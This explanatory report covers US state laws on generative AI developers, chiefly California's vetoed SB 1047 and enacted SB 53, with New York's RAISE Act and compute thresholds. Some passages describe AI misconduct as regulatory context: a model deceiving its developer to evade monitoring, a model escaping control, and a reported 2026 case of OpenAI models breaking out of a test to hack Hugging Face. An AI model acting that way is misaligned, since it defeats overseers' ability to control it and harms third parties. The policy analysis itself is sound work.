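# US state laws on generative AI and their effect on model developers

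## How a state law reaches an AI developer

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio, video or code from patterns learned from training data. No comprehensive federal statute governs how companies in the United States build it. Since 2024, state legislatures have been writing their own rules on training data, the labelling of AI output, state agency purchases and the safety of the most powerful models. Some of these rules bind the companies that train models, but most state AI laws bind others, such as insurers or people who make fake sexual images.

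State politicians give federal inaction as a reason for acting. Governor Gavin Newsom's press release on signing California's law on the safety of advanced models, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), cited the "failure of the federal government to enact comprehensive, sensible AI policy". Nine months later Congress was still stalled, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Some narrow federal rules exist. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage*, a list of AI laws that affect private companies, has one federal entry for 2023 to 2025, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images published without consent. The Trump administration wants Congress to preempt many state AI laws (displace them with federal law), but Congress has not done so.

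### From bill to enforceable duty

A state law starts as a bill in one chamber of the legislature. The bill's prefix shows which chamber: SB or S for a senate, and AB, HB or A for an assembly or house. Once both chambers have passed the same text, the governor can sign or veto it, and in most states two thirds of each chamber can override a veto. In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill by Senator Scott Wiener. A year later he signed Wiener's lighter safety bill, SB 53.

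Bargaining over a state bill can continue after the legislature passes it, and even after the governor signs it. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul didn't sign it until that December. New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will then pass agreed changes, known as a chapter amendment. The law firm Steptoe's legislative tracker (2026) therefore has two entries for RAISE, one for the original act and one for a second pair of bills, A 9449 and S 8828.

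A signed law can also be delayed or changed before it takes effect. Governor Jared Polis asked legislators to rework Colorado's AI Act of 2024, but a special session in 2025 only postponed it to 30 June 2026, according to Hayden (2026) in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies. The legislature cut the act back heavily in 2026, so a company that started preparing in 2024 would have prepared for duties that changed before they applied.

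The state attorney general is usually the enforcer and can sue a company for a civil penalty, as under SB 53. A different state office may receive the company's reports. Under SB 53, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Hayden notes that Utah instead lets its Division of Consumer Protection fine businesses that fail to disclose their use of AI, and that California's law on companion chatbots lets people who suffer harm sue for themselves. Private suits are harder for a developer to predict than state enforcement, since no public official decides how many to bring.

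The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) notes that many of the leading developers, including Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, have their headquarters in California. New York and Illinois mostly have to regulate companies based in other states. They can do this because a state may regulate what companies do to and sell to its residents, and a company that deliberately serves those residents can generally be sued in the state's courts over that business. According to the legislative digest on CalMatters, the duty in California's training-data law arises when a system "is made publicly available to Californians", so it applies regardless of where the company trained the system.

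Under the US Constitution, a state may not favour its own businesses over those of other states, and a court can strike down a law whose burden on interstate commerce clearly outweighs its local benefit. But a law is not invalid merely because it affects out-of-state producers. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from closely confined pigs, although farmers outside California raise nearly all of those pigs.

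A developer could in principle withdraw from a state or build a separate version for it. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, as global companies did with the European Union's data protection rules. This forecast is plausible where a law requires developers to publish a document, because a safety report posted online for one state can be read in every other.

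### Developers, deployers and four kinds of duty

State laws distinguish between developers, which train models, and deployers, the businesses or agencies that use a model or system somebody else has built. *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), by the bill-tracking firm MultiState, sorts laws this way. Its examples include SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish a document on how they handle catastrophic risk, and Maryland's HB 820, which sets conditions on health insurers and others who use AI to review claims for care. HB 820 places no duty on the company that trained the model. One company can hold both roles, for example if it trains a model and also uses another company's software to screen job applicants. A deployer's duties can also affect the developer indirectly, when the deployer asks its supplier for the test results or paperwork it needs to comply.

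A legislature might also want to bind parties outside these roles. CSIS notes that SB 1047 would have placed obligations on auditors and companies that rent out computing power as well as on model developers, whereas SB 53 and RAISE bind only model developers.

Four kinds of duty matter most for developers of generative AI.

*Reporting on catastrophic risk.* California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most powerful models to publish how they assess and limit the risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, and to report serious incidents to the state. These laws apply to very few companies.

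California's AB 2013 requires developers to post documentation about the data used to train a generative AI system. It applies to far more companies than the safety laws do, because it has no comparable threshold of size or power and covers systems released since the start of 2022.

*Labelling AI output.* Another group of laws is meant to help people recognise AI output. Some require marks embedded in generated images or recordings, or a free tool for detecting such content. Others require disclosure that a chatbot is not human. Depending on the law, the duty falls on the developer, the chatbot's operator or a platform that hosts content.

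*Conditions on government purchase.* A state is also a large customer, and it can refuse to buy from a developer that does not meet its terms. It can enforce those terms without a lawsuit by withholding or ending a contract, though a developer that sells nothing to the state can ignore them.

Colorado's AI Act does not fit this grouping. As passed in 2024, it required both developers and deployers to take care that AI systems do not discriminate in decisions on matters such as jobs and housing. It was the broadest attempt to regulate both roles in one law.

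### How many laws bind developers

The totals cited in the political debate are large. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted 1,208 AI-related bills in 2025, with some in every state, and 144 that became law, up from 634 bills and 99 laws in 2024. But the firm defines "AI-related" broadly, including self-driving cars, facial recognition and budget items. Of the 144 laws, 67 dealt with deepfakes, 27 contained no mandate (many set up study groups) and 22 bound only public bodies. The remaining 28, about a fifth, placed specific mandates on private developers or deployers.

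Fewer still are general rules for developers. When MultiState went through the mandates one by one in November 2025 it had 26 on its list, of which 16 fell on deployers and six were narrow rules, on chatbots and health care, that mostly touched both roles. It classed only four as broad mandates on developers:

- California's SB 53;
- Texas's HB 149, which bans the use of AI for certain ends, such as encouraging self-harm;
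- California's AB 316, which stops a defendant from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously;
- California's AB 853, on platforms that host generative AI systems.

RAISE, which Hochul signed a month later, belongs in the same group. Even this short list overstates the total, since it includes AB 316, which removes a legal defence but doesn't require developers to file or publish anything.

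Hayden examined 276 state laws from 2023 to 2025 and found that a smaller share, 33 laws or 12%, had rules specific to developers or deployers. Those 33 laws came from 12 states. Using stricter criteria, the Future of Privacy Forum lists 27 laws in 14 states over the same period. All these counts include laws that bind only deployers, so the number that bind model developers is lower still.

Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) gives the best count of bills for 2026, at more than 1,500 in 45 states. Engine lobbies for startups and has an interest in making the volume look heavy, but a policy researcher cited by the Associated Press also put the number above 2025's. The number of laws enacted has not risen similarly. Babwah Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counted 109 new AI laws in 29 states by 1 July, compared with 121 by the same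 date in 2025. His centre at New York University counted 159 laws for all of 2025, while MultiState counted 144, so their figures should not be combined in one series.

The 109 is also a minimum for the year. California's legislature finished its session only at the end of August, and by mid-September Newsom had signed bills on chatbots and independent audits and had many others left to consider (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). In December, a release from a technology trade association described AI bills in nearly every state that held a session (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*).

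Few states have laws on the most powerful models so far. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) covers California, New York and Illinois, which have enacted them. Connecticut has adopted one part of these laws, protection for whistleblowers at the companies that develop such models. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts were still at an earlier stage when CSIS made its comparison in June.

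### Training compute as a legal threshold

A law that covers only the most powerful models needs a way to identify them. State legislators have settled on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. CSIS traces the idea of such a high compute threshold to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

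The 10^26 figure is a total number of operations. CSIS defines the usual abbreviation, FLOPs, as operations "per second", but that measures a chip's speed, and the law would not make sense if read that way. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, 30,000 chips take about 96 days to reach 10^26 and 60,000 take half as long, but the legal result is the same.

Engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

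training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that it processes. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. Producing a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and then working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

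Take a model with 400 billion parameters (4 × 10^11) and 40 trillion training tokens (4 × 10^13):

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

The model in the example is 4% under the threshold, and training it on another 1.7 trillion tokens would put it over. SB 53 adds to the original training run the computing that the developer uses for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers to practice tasks. If the developer uses more than 4 × 10^24 operations on it, the law will cover the model even though it didn't when the first run ended.

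The example assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the calculation counts only those active parameters. With 40 billion active out of 400 billion, the same training data would take about 9.6 × 10^24 operations, a tenth as much. Two models advertised as having 400 billion parameters can therefore differ greatly in the amount of compute the law counts.

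Compute has a practical advantage over tests of ability because a developer can estimate it before training starts. This lets SB 53 define a frontier developer to include a company that has only begun training but intends to use the threshold amount of compute. The definition is based on the compute that the company itself has used or intends to use, so on a natural reading, a business that lightly adapts someone else's frontier model does not become a frontier developer.

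A fixed compute threshold is an imperfect proxy for danger because better methods can produce an equally capable model with fewer operations. In SB 53's findings, California's legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks too. The law directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027. The European Union instead uses a lower threshold and can designate smaller models individually.

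SB 53 places heavier duties on large frontier developers, defined as frontier developers whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A startup that raises enough capital to train a model using more than 10^26 operations but earns $50 million a year has only the lighter duties.

### The main laws and bills

The dates below show when a governor acted and when the duties begin. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) dates the enactment of RAISE to 19 December 2025, and Dunne dates the signing of the Illinois act to 6 July 2026. The starting dates for RAISE, Colorado's act and California's SB 942 come from AI Law Tracker's registry.

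| State | Bill | Subject | Signed or vetoed | In force, or status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 1047 | Safety of frontier models | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | Never became law |
| California | SB 53 | Catastrophic risk: public frameworks, reports, incidents | Signed 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| New York | A 6453 / S 6953 (RAISE Act), with A 9449 / S 8828 | Catastrophic risk: frameworks, incidents | Signed 19 December 2025 | 1 January 2027 |
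| Illinois | SB 315 | Catastrophic risk, with yearly outside audits | Signed 6 July 2026 | Enacted |
| California | AB 2013 | Documentation of training data | Signed 28 September 2024 | 1 January 2026 |
| California | SB 942 | Marks in AI output and tools to detect it | Signed 19 September 2024 | 2 August 2026 |
| California | AB 853 | Extends SB 942 to platforms | Signed 13 October 2025 | Hosting-platform duties from 2027 |
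| California | SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Signed 13 October 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| Colorado | SB 24-205 | Discrimination by AI in important decisions | Signed 17 May 2024 | Postponed, then rewritten; 1 January 2027 |
| Texas | HB 149 | Banned uses of AI; duties of public bodies | Signed 22 June 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| California | SB 896 | State agencies' use of generative AI | Signed 29 September 2024 | 1 January 2025 |

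## California's SB 1047, the frontier safety bill vetoed in 2024

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have been the first state law on the safety of the most powerful AI models. The Assembly passed it on 28 August 2024, the Senate approved the final text a day later, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Later laws on frontier models took much of their structure from it.

### Which models the bill covered

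The enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), set two conditions for a "covered model", though supporters usually mentioned only the one about cost. Training had to use more than 10^26 operations, and that computing had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began.

The compute and cost thresholds both matter because computing gets cheaper. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs $139 million and the bill would have covered the model, but at any price below about $1.44 an hour, the run costs less than $100 million and the model would not have been covered.

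The bill set a separate threshold for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on new data). A fine-tuned model would have counted as a new covered model only if the developer started from a covered model, used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on the fine-tuning. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), which omits the cost condition, points out that fine-tuning a model trained with less than 10^26 operations apparently would not have counted at all. If so, a developer could have trained a model with 9.6 × 10^25 operations, passed 10^26 through later fine-tuning and stayed outside the bill. SB 53 closes that gap by counting later fine-tuning.

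Many of the developer's duties also extended to "derivatives" of its model, such as unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. The definition included a copy with a smaller amount of fine-tuning only if that fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded a copy fine-tuned for $50,000, although cheap fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. The drafters probably didn't intend that exclusion, and a developer might still have been responsible for harm that its original model "materially enabled".

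### What the bill required

The duties centred on "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from conduct by a model, with little human oversight, that would be a crime if a person did it. The definition covered other comparably grave harms but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

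Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse and write a safety and security protocol. The bill required the protocol to explain how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had complied. The developer would also have had to publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full one on request.

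The bill also required a developer to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which both critics and supporters called a kill switch. This meant stopping training and every copy of the model under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves.

Before releasing a model, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause critical harm, keep records that would let third parties repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have released or used the model. This was the bill's strictest provision because it restricted what a company could do as well as what it had to disclose.

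From 2026, the bill would also have required the developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance, and to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. A senior officer would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. The developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. Theft of the model's weights (its trained parameters), a failure of controls, or a model acting without a user's request could have counted as an incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if it caused no damage.

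The bill would also have imposed duties on companies that rent out computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second, enough to perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days at full speed. When a customer rented enough capacity to train a covered model, the operator would have had to identify the customer, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and be able to cut off the customer's access.

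The bill would have let the attorney general sue over violations and seek damages, court orders and penalties. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30% for a repeat violation. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered how its safety protocol compared with those of other developers, so the expected standard could have risen as the industry improved.

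The bill would have protected whistleblowers, including contractors. It would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve new compute thresholds and audit rules each year, and started planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

### The arguments over the bill

The Office of Senator Scott Wiener presented SB 1047 as a "light touch" measure that wrote the largest companies' voluntary commitments into law. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called it the "bare minimum" and noted that companies would need no licence and would assess their own risks. That is accurate but understates the bill, because a developer that misjudged an unreasonable risk could have been sued for releasing the model. Some AI company employees considered testing for severe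 harms "feasible and appropriate", according to a statement quoted in Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two of the eight California Democrats in Congress who had urged Newsom to veto the bill, wrote that the standards and tests it relied on were "significantly underdeveloped". They wanted laws aimed at harms people could already see, such as scams and fake pornography, and federal controls on the physical materials needed to make weapons. Bengio and colleagues conceded that the timing of the risks was uncertain but thought some catastrophes could come within years.

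Opponents also disputed whether the law should regulate the development of models or their use. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from a coalition of opponents, objected that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". The eight members of Congress, whose letter Roll Call (2024) quoted, thought it unreasonable to expect developers "to completely control what end users do". The bill required only reasonable care, which is much less than complete control. But the objection is a serious one for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Their developer cannot recall them, so it would have had to judge before release what others might later do to them. Lofgren and Eshoo expected developers to respond by keeping their best models closed.

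OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should handle national security risks, and that states would compete with it for scarce experts. Bengio and colleagues replied that Congress was gridlocked, and so far they have been right. Lofgren and Representative Ro Khanna, another of the eight, nevertheless told Mission Local in 2026 that they did not regret their opposition, and Khanna still preferred a federal regulator.

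The economic objection was that AI companies would leave California. OpenAI predicted that engineers would go elsewhere, and a Reuters story in ThePrint reported that Google and Meta had also written to Wiener with concerns. According to Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*, many startups and venture capitalists called the bill an overreach for a technology in its infancy. Bengio and colleagues answered that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, so companies could not escape it by moving their headquarters. A company could still have withheld a model from Californians, however. The $100 million floor spared nearly all startups from direct duties, but those that build on other companies' open models would have suffered if developers had stopped releasing them.

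Anthropic took a position between the bill's supporters and its opponents. It had offered to support the bill if it was amended, and the Assembly adopted many of the changes it requested in August. The amended bill dropped a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred. Anthropic (2024) then told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain. It approved of requiring companies to have a safety protocol and be honest about it, and of linking their liability to the protocol's quality. It remained uneasy about the audit rules, the attorney general's power to seek orders before harm, the short deadline for incident reports and the customer checks.

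Anthropic's letter also explains why informed people disagreed so sharply about the bill. Fast progress in AI makes regulation urgent, but it may also soon make today's best safety methods out of date. Anthropic proposed requiring developers to have a safety process but letting them decide its content, with more prescriptive rules perhaps two or three years later.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

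Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, differed from OpenAI on federal control, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" and that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His main objection was to the bill's threshold. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous.

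Newsom identified a real gap in SB 1047, which did not cover cheaper models, but by itself that is an argument for a broader law. His veto left the gap open. If a $20 million model can help someone build a weapon, exempting a $200 million model as well protects nobody. The legislature could have lowered the threshold or added a test of what a model can do. SB 1047 partly addressed the problem by having a state agency update the compute threshold every year from 2027. But the agency could not have lowered the $100 million cost threshold, so the bill would not have covered cheaper models however dangerous they became.

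Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings and applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. This objection points towards rules for particular uses, with lighter duties or none for the rest. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) described him as finding the bill both "insufficiently broad" and "overly sweeping". Senator Scott Wiener made the same observation more bluntly in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*.

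The two complaints are compatible if the aim is a law that covers more models but sets stricter requirements for riskier ones. However, rules on use are a poor substitute for safety testing when a general-purpose model could help with an attack. The same model drafts emails and answers questions about viruses, and its developer cannot know in advance who will ask what. A post on the blog thezvi raised a related objection, that restrictions on use cannot be enforced once an unsafe system exists.

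Newsom later signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold as SB 1047. This suggests that the threshold was not decisive in his veto. SB 53 drops the cost floor, which widens its reach a little, but reserves its heavier duties for companies with large revenues. A small developer of a dangerous specialised model would still be exempt from those duties. The two bills differ most in how demanding their obligations are.

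### The California Report on Frontier AI Policy

Newsom's remaining objection was that the bill lacked an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. On the day of the veto, he asked three experts to help produce one: the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). Li had already publicly opposed SB 1047, and Bengio (2024) had written an article in *Fortune* to rebut her.

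The group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses and issued the final version on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) endorsed no bill. It argued that policymakers can have evidence of a risk before any harm happens, just as people can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without seeing one explode. It also found that evidence of weapons risks had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

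Their recommendations follow a principle of "trust but verify":

- **Disclosure.** Developers should publish more about their training data, safety and security practices, tests before release and the effects of their models in use. An index of major developers for 2024 gave them an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks.
- **Third-party evaluation.** Outside researchers should be able to test models without fear of a ban or a lawsuit under the company's terms of service. This differs from SB 1047's audits, in which a hired firm would have checked compliance with the law.
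- **Whistleblower protection.** Lawmakers should consider protecting people who report dangerous conduct that breaks company policy but no law.
- **Incident reporting.** Developers should have to report a narrow set of harms at first, while users could report voluntarily. The state could widen the list as it learned.

Bommasani and colleagues partly agreed with Newsom about thresholds. They wrote that training compute predicts risk poorly and that lawmakers should not use it alone, though it may work as an easy first filter. Test results and numbers of users are better indicators of risk, but a developer learns these only after training or release, so SB 1047's duties before training could not have depended on them. The group also warned against generic measures of company size, because small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build influential models. SB 53's revenue test is in some tension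 with that advice.

### What later laws kept

CSIS finds that SB 1047 and its successors share core requirements for developers to write and publish a safety framework, assess risk and take measures to reduce it. The provisions that went furthest beyond existing company practice were less likely to carry over into the successors.

| Provision of SB 1047 | In later state laws |
|---|---|
| Published safety protocol | Kept in SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 |
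| Incident reports within 72 hours | 72 hours in RAISE; up to 15 days in SB 53 |
| Whistleblower protection | Kept in SB 53, absent from RAISE |
| Annual outside audit | Absent from SB 53 and RAISE; required by SB 315 |
| Ability to shut a model down | Absent from all three |
| Customer checks by computing clusters | Absent from SB 53 and RAISE |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Absent from SB 53 |
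| Planning for CalCompute | Kept in SB 53 |

Of the SB 1047 requirements that California did not enact, audits came closest to becoming law. Legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025, a month after the expert report, but removed it from the final text, which requires developers only to disclose whether they use outside evaluators. Shutdown and audit requirements came under discussion again in 2026, after incidents that SB 53's reporting rules did not cover.

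SB 53 also lacks SB 1047's link between a company's liability for harm and the quality of its safety protocol. Anthropic had warned in 2024 that if a law relied on disclosure alone, a company could publish very weak safety plans and face nothing worse than public disapproval.

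## California's SB 53, the first frontier safety law in force

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful models to explain publicly how they handle catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents, but it mostly lets them choose their own safety measures.

The bill was stricter for much of its time in the legislature. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for a hearing on 11 September, legislators had by then dropped an audit requirement that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million. Anthropic supported the amended bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet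 and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, still opposed it unless legislators amended it further.

### Duties for all frontier developers and for large ones

Most of SB 53's duties fall on large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | No duty | Publish it, follow it, review it yearly |
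| Report at release | Basic facts about the model | Summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role |
| Internal use of models | No duty | Confidential summaries to Cal OES |
| Critical safety incidents | Report them | Same duty |
| False statements | None about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it | None about compliance with the framework |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation; notice of rights | Anonymous internal channel |
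| Civil penalty | None specified | Up to $1 million per violation |

The penalty clause in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers only large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer would break the law if it hid a critical safety incident, but it would not face the $1 million penalty. The attorney general might still sue it under California's general law on unfair business practices, where penalties are much smaller.

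### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of the duties depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the harm must be very large: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also contribute to the harm in one of three ways:

- it gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
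- it carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition requires both the scale of harm and one of the three kinds of conduct. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* presents them as alternatives, which makes the law look much broader than it is. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal think tank LawAI, notes that a cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out therefore falls outside the definition, however much damage it does. Hundreds of deaths at different times and places might not count either, since they may not come from a single incident.

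The law also excludes risks from lawful federal activity and from information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. A developer therefore can't excuse dangerous output by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. The law does not count a fall in a company's share price as property damage.

### The framework and the release report

A large frontier developer's framework must cover ten subjects. It must describe how the company sets and tests for thresholds of dangerous capability, what mitigations it applies, and how it reviews the tests and mitigations before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house. It must also cover the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, the response to critical safety incidents, and risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Finally,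 it must explain how the company draws on national and international standards and industry best practice, when it updates the framework, and how it makes sure staff follow it.

The developer only has to describe its approach to each subject. The law sets no threshold at which a capability becomes too dangerous and no test that a model must pass. A company that seldom uses outside assessors could apparently comply by saying so.

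Once a company has published its framework, the law requires the company to follow it. If a developer promises to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons and then releases one without the test, it has broken state law. A competitor that never made the promise can release an untested model without breaking this part of the law.

A developer can change its promises, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute doesn't make clear whether a change takes effect when the developer makes it or when the developer publishes it. If a company dropped a promised test on 1 March, released a model on 10 March and published the change at the end of the month, a court would have to decide which version applied on the day of release.

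Developers must also publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic version, which could fit on half a page, gives the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and anything else they did to follow the framework for that model. They may put this in a system card, which most of them already published.

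"Deploying" a model means making it available to third parties, except when the access is mainly for development or evaluation. A company can therefore give a model to outside testers, or have its own staff use it for months, before it must publish a report.

### Confidential summaries on internal use

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said internal use needed separate treatment because the most serious risks may emerge well before release. For example, a developer might have a new model write much of the company's code while the model was learning to evade the company's monitoring. Large frontier developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule and tells Cal OES in writing.

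An earlier version of the bill would have made companies' assessments of internal use public. Under the final law, only Cal OES staff with a specific need may see the summaries, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request. The law also doesn't specify how often a company should make these assessments or by what method, so the value of the summaries depends on what the company promised in its framework.

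The business groups argued that quarterly reports were unnecessary and that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal them from Cal OES. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, a generally favourable commentary from a libertarian think tank, warned that important filings could be lost among routine ones. The flexible schedule partly addresses the complaint about frequency. The other risks depend on whether Cal OES can protect the summaries and has staff who understand them.

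### Critical safety incidents

All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, which are of four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to bring it out does not count.

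The physical-harm conditions exclude some events that most people would consider serious. If a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the theft would not meet the first definition. An earlier draft required developers to report such thefts, according to a December 2025 San Francisco Public Press investigation of the bill's final amendments. Property damage alone can meet the second definition, but presumably only above $1 billion, given how the law defines catastrophic risk.

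Only the fourth kind clearly covers a warning sign before anyone suffers harm. It requires the model to deceive its developer, so deceiving a user or another company is not enough. The exclusion for evaluations doesn't cover every test, however. If a model deceived its developer during an ordinary coding test, that could still count, because the developer didn't design the test to provoke deception.

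A model could therefore break out of a test and hack another company without triggering a report, as long as it injured nobody, caused less than $1 billion in damage and did not deceive its developer. Such a case arose in 2026, when OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face and OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

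A developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. The report must include the date, a brief description, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident and whether it involved internal use of a frontier model. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection read these as separate duties, so a company that has called the police must still report to Cal OES. The business groups objected that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days, but the law lets it amend its report later.

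Members of the public can also report incidents, but Cal OES must review only the reports that developers submit. The reports are exempt from public records requests. From 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and governor an annual summary with the names removed. Because the law covers so few companies, it may be hard to include much detail without revealing which one was involved. Cal OES and the attorney general may also share individual reports with other state agencies or the federal government. But LawAI finds no clear power for Cal OES to make a company change its behaviour after an incident.

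The law also lets developers follow future federal rules on incident reporting in place of California's. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its requirements are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the designated rules, even if they don't require it to report to California. Breaking those rules would violate SB 53, so federal guidance with no legal force of its own could become enforceable in California against any developer that chose to follow it. The option applies only to incident reporting, so the developer would still have to give the state its framework, release reports and internal-use summaries.

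### False statements, redactions and penalties

No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their framework. A statement is exempt if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim could still be a violation.

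Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. They must also keep the full text for five years. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general see the full safety protocol on request. SB 53 has no such provision, so the attorney general would probably have to open an investigation to see the redacted passages.

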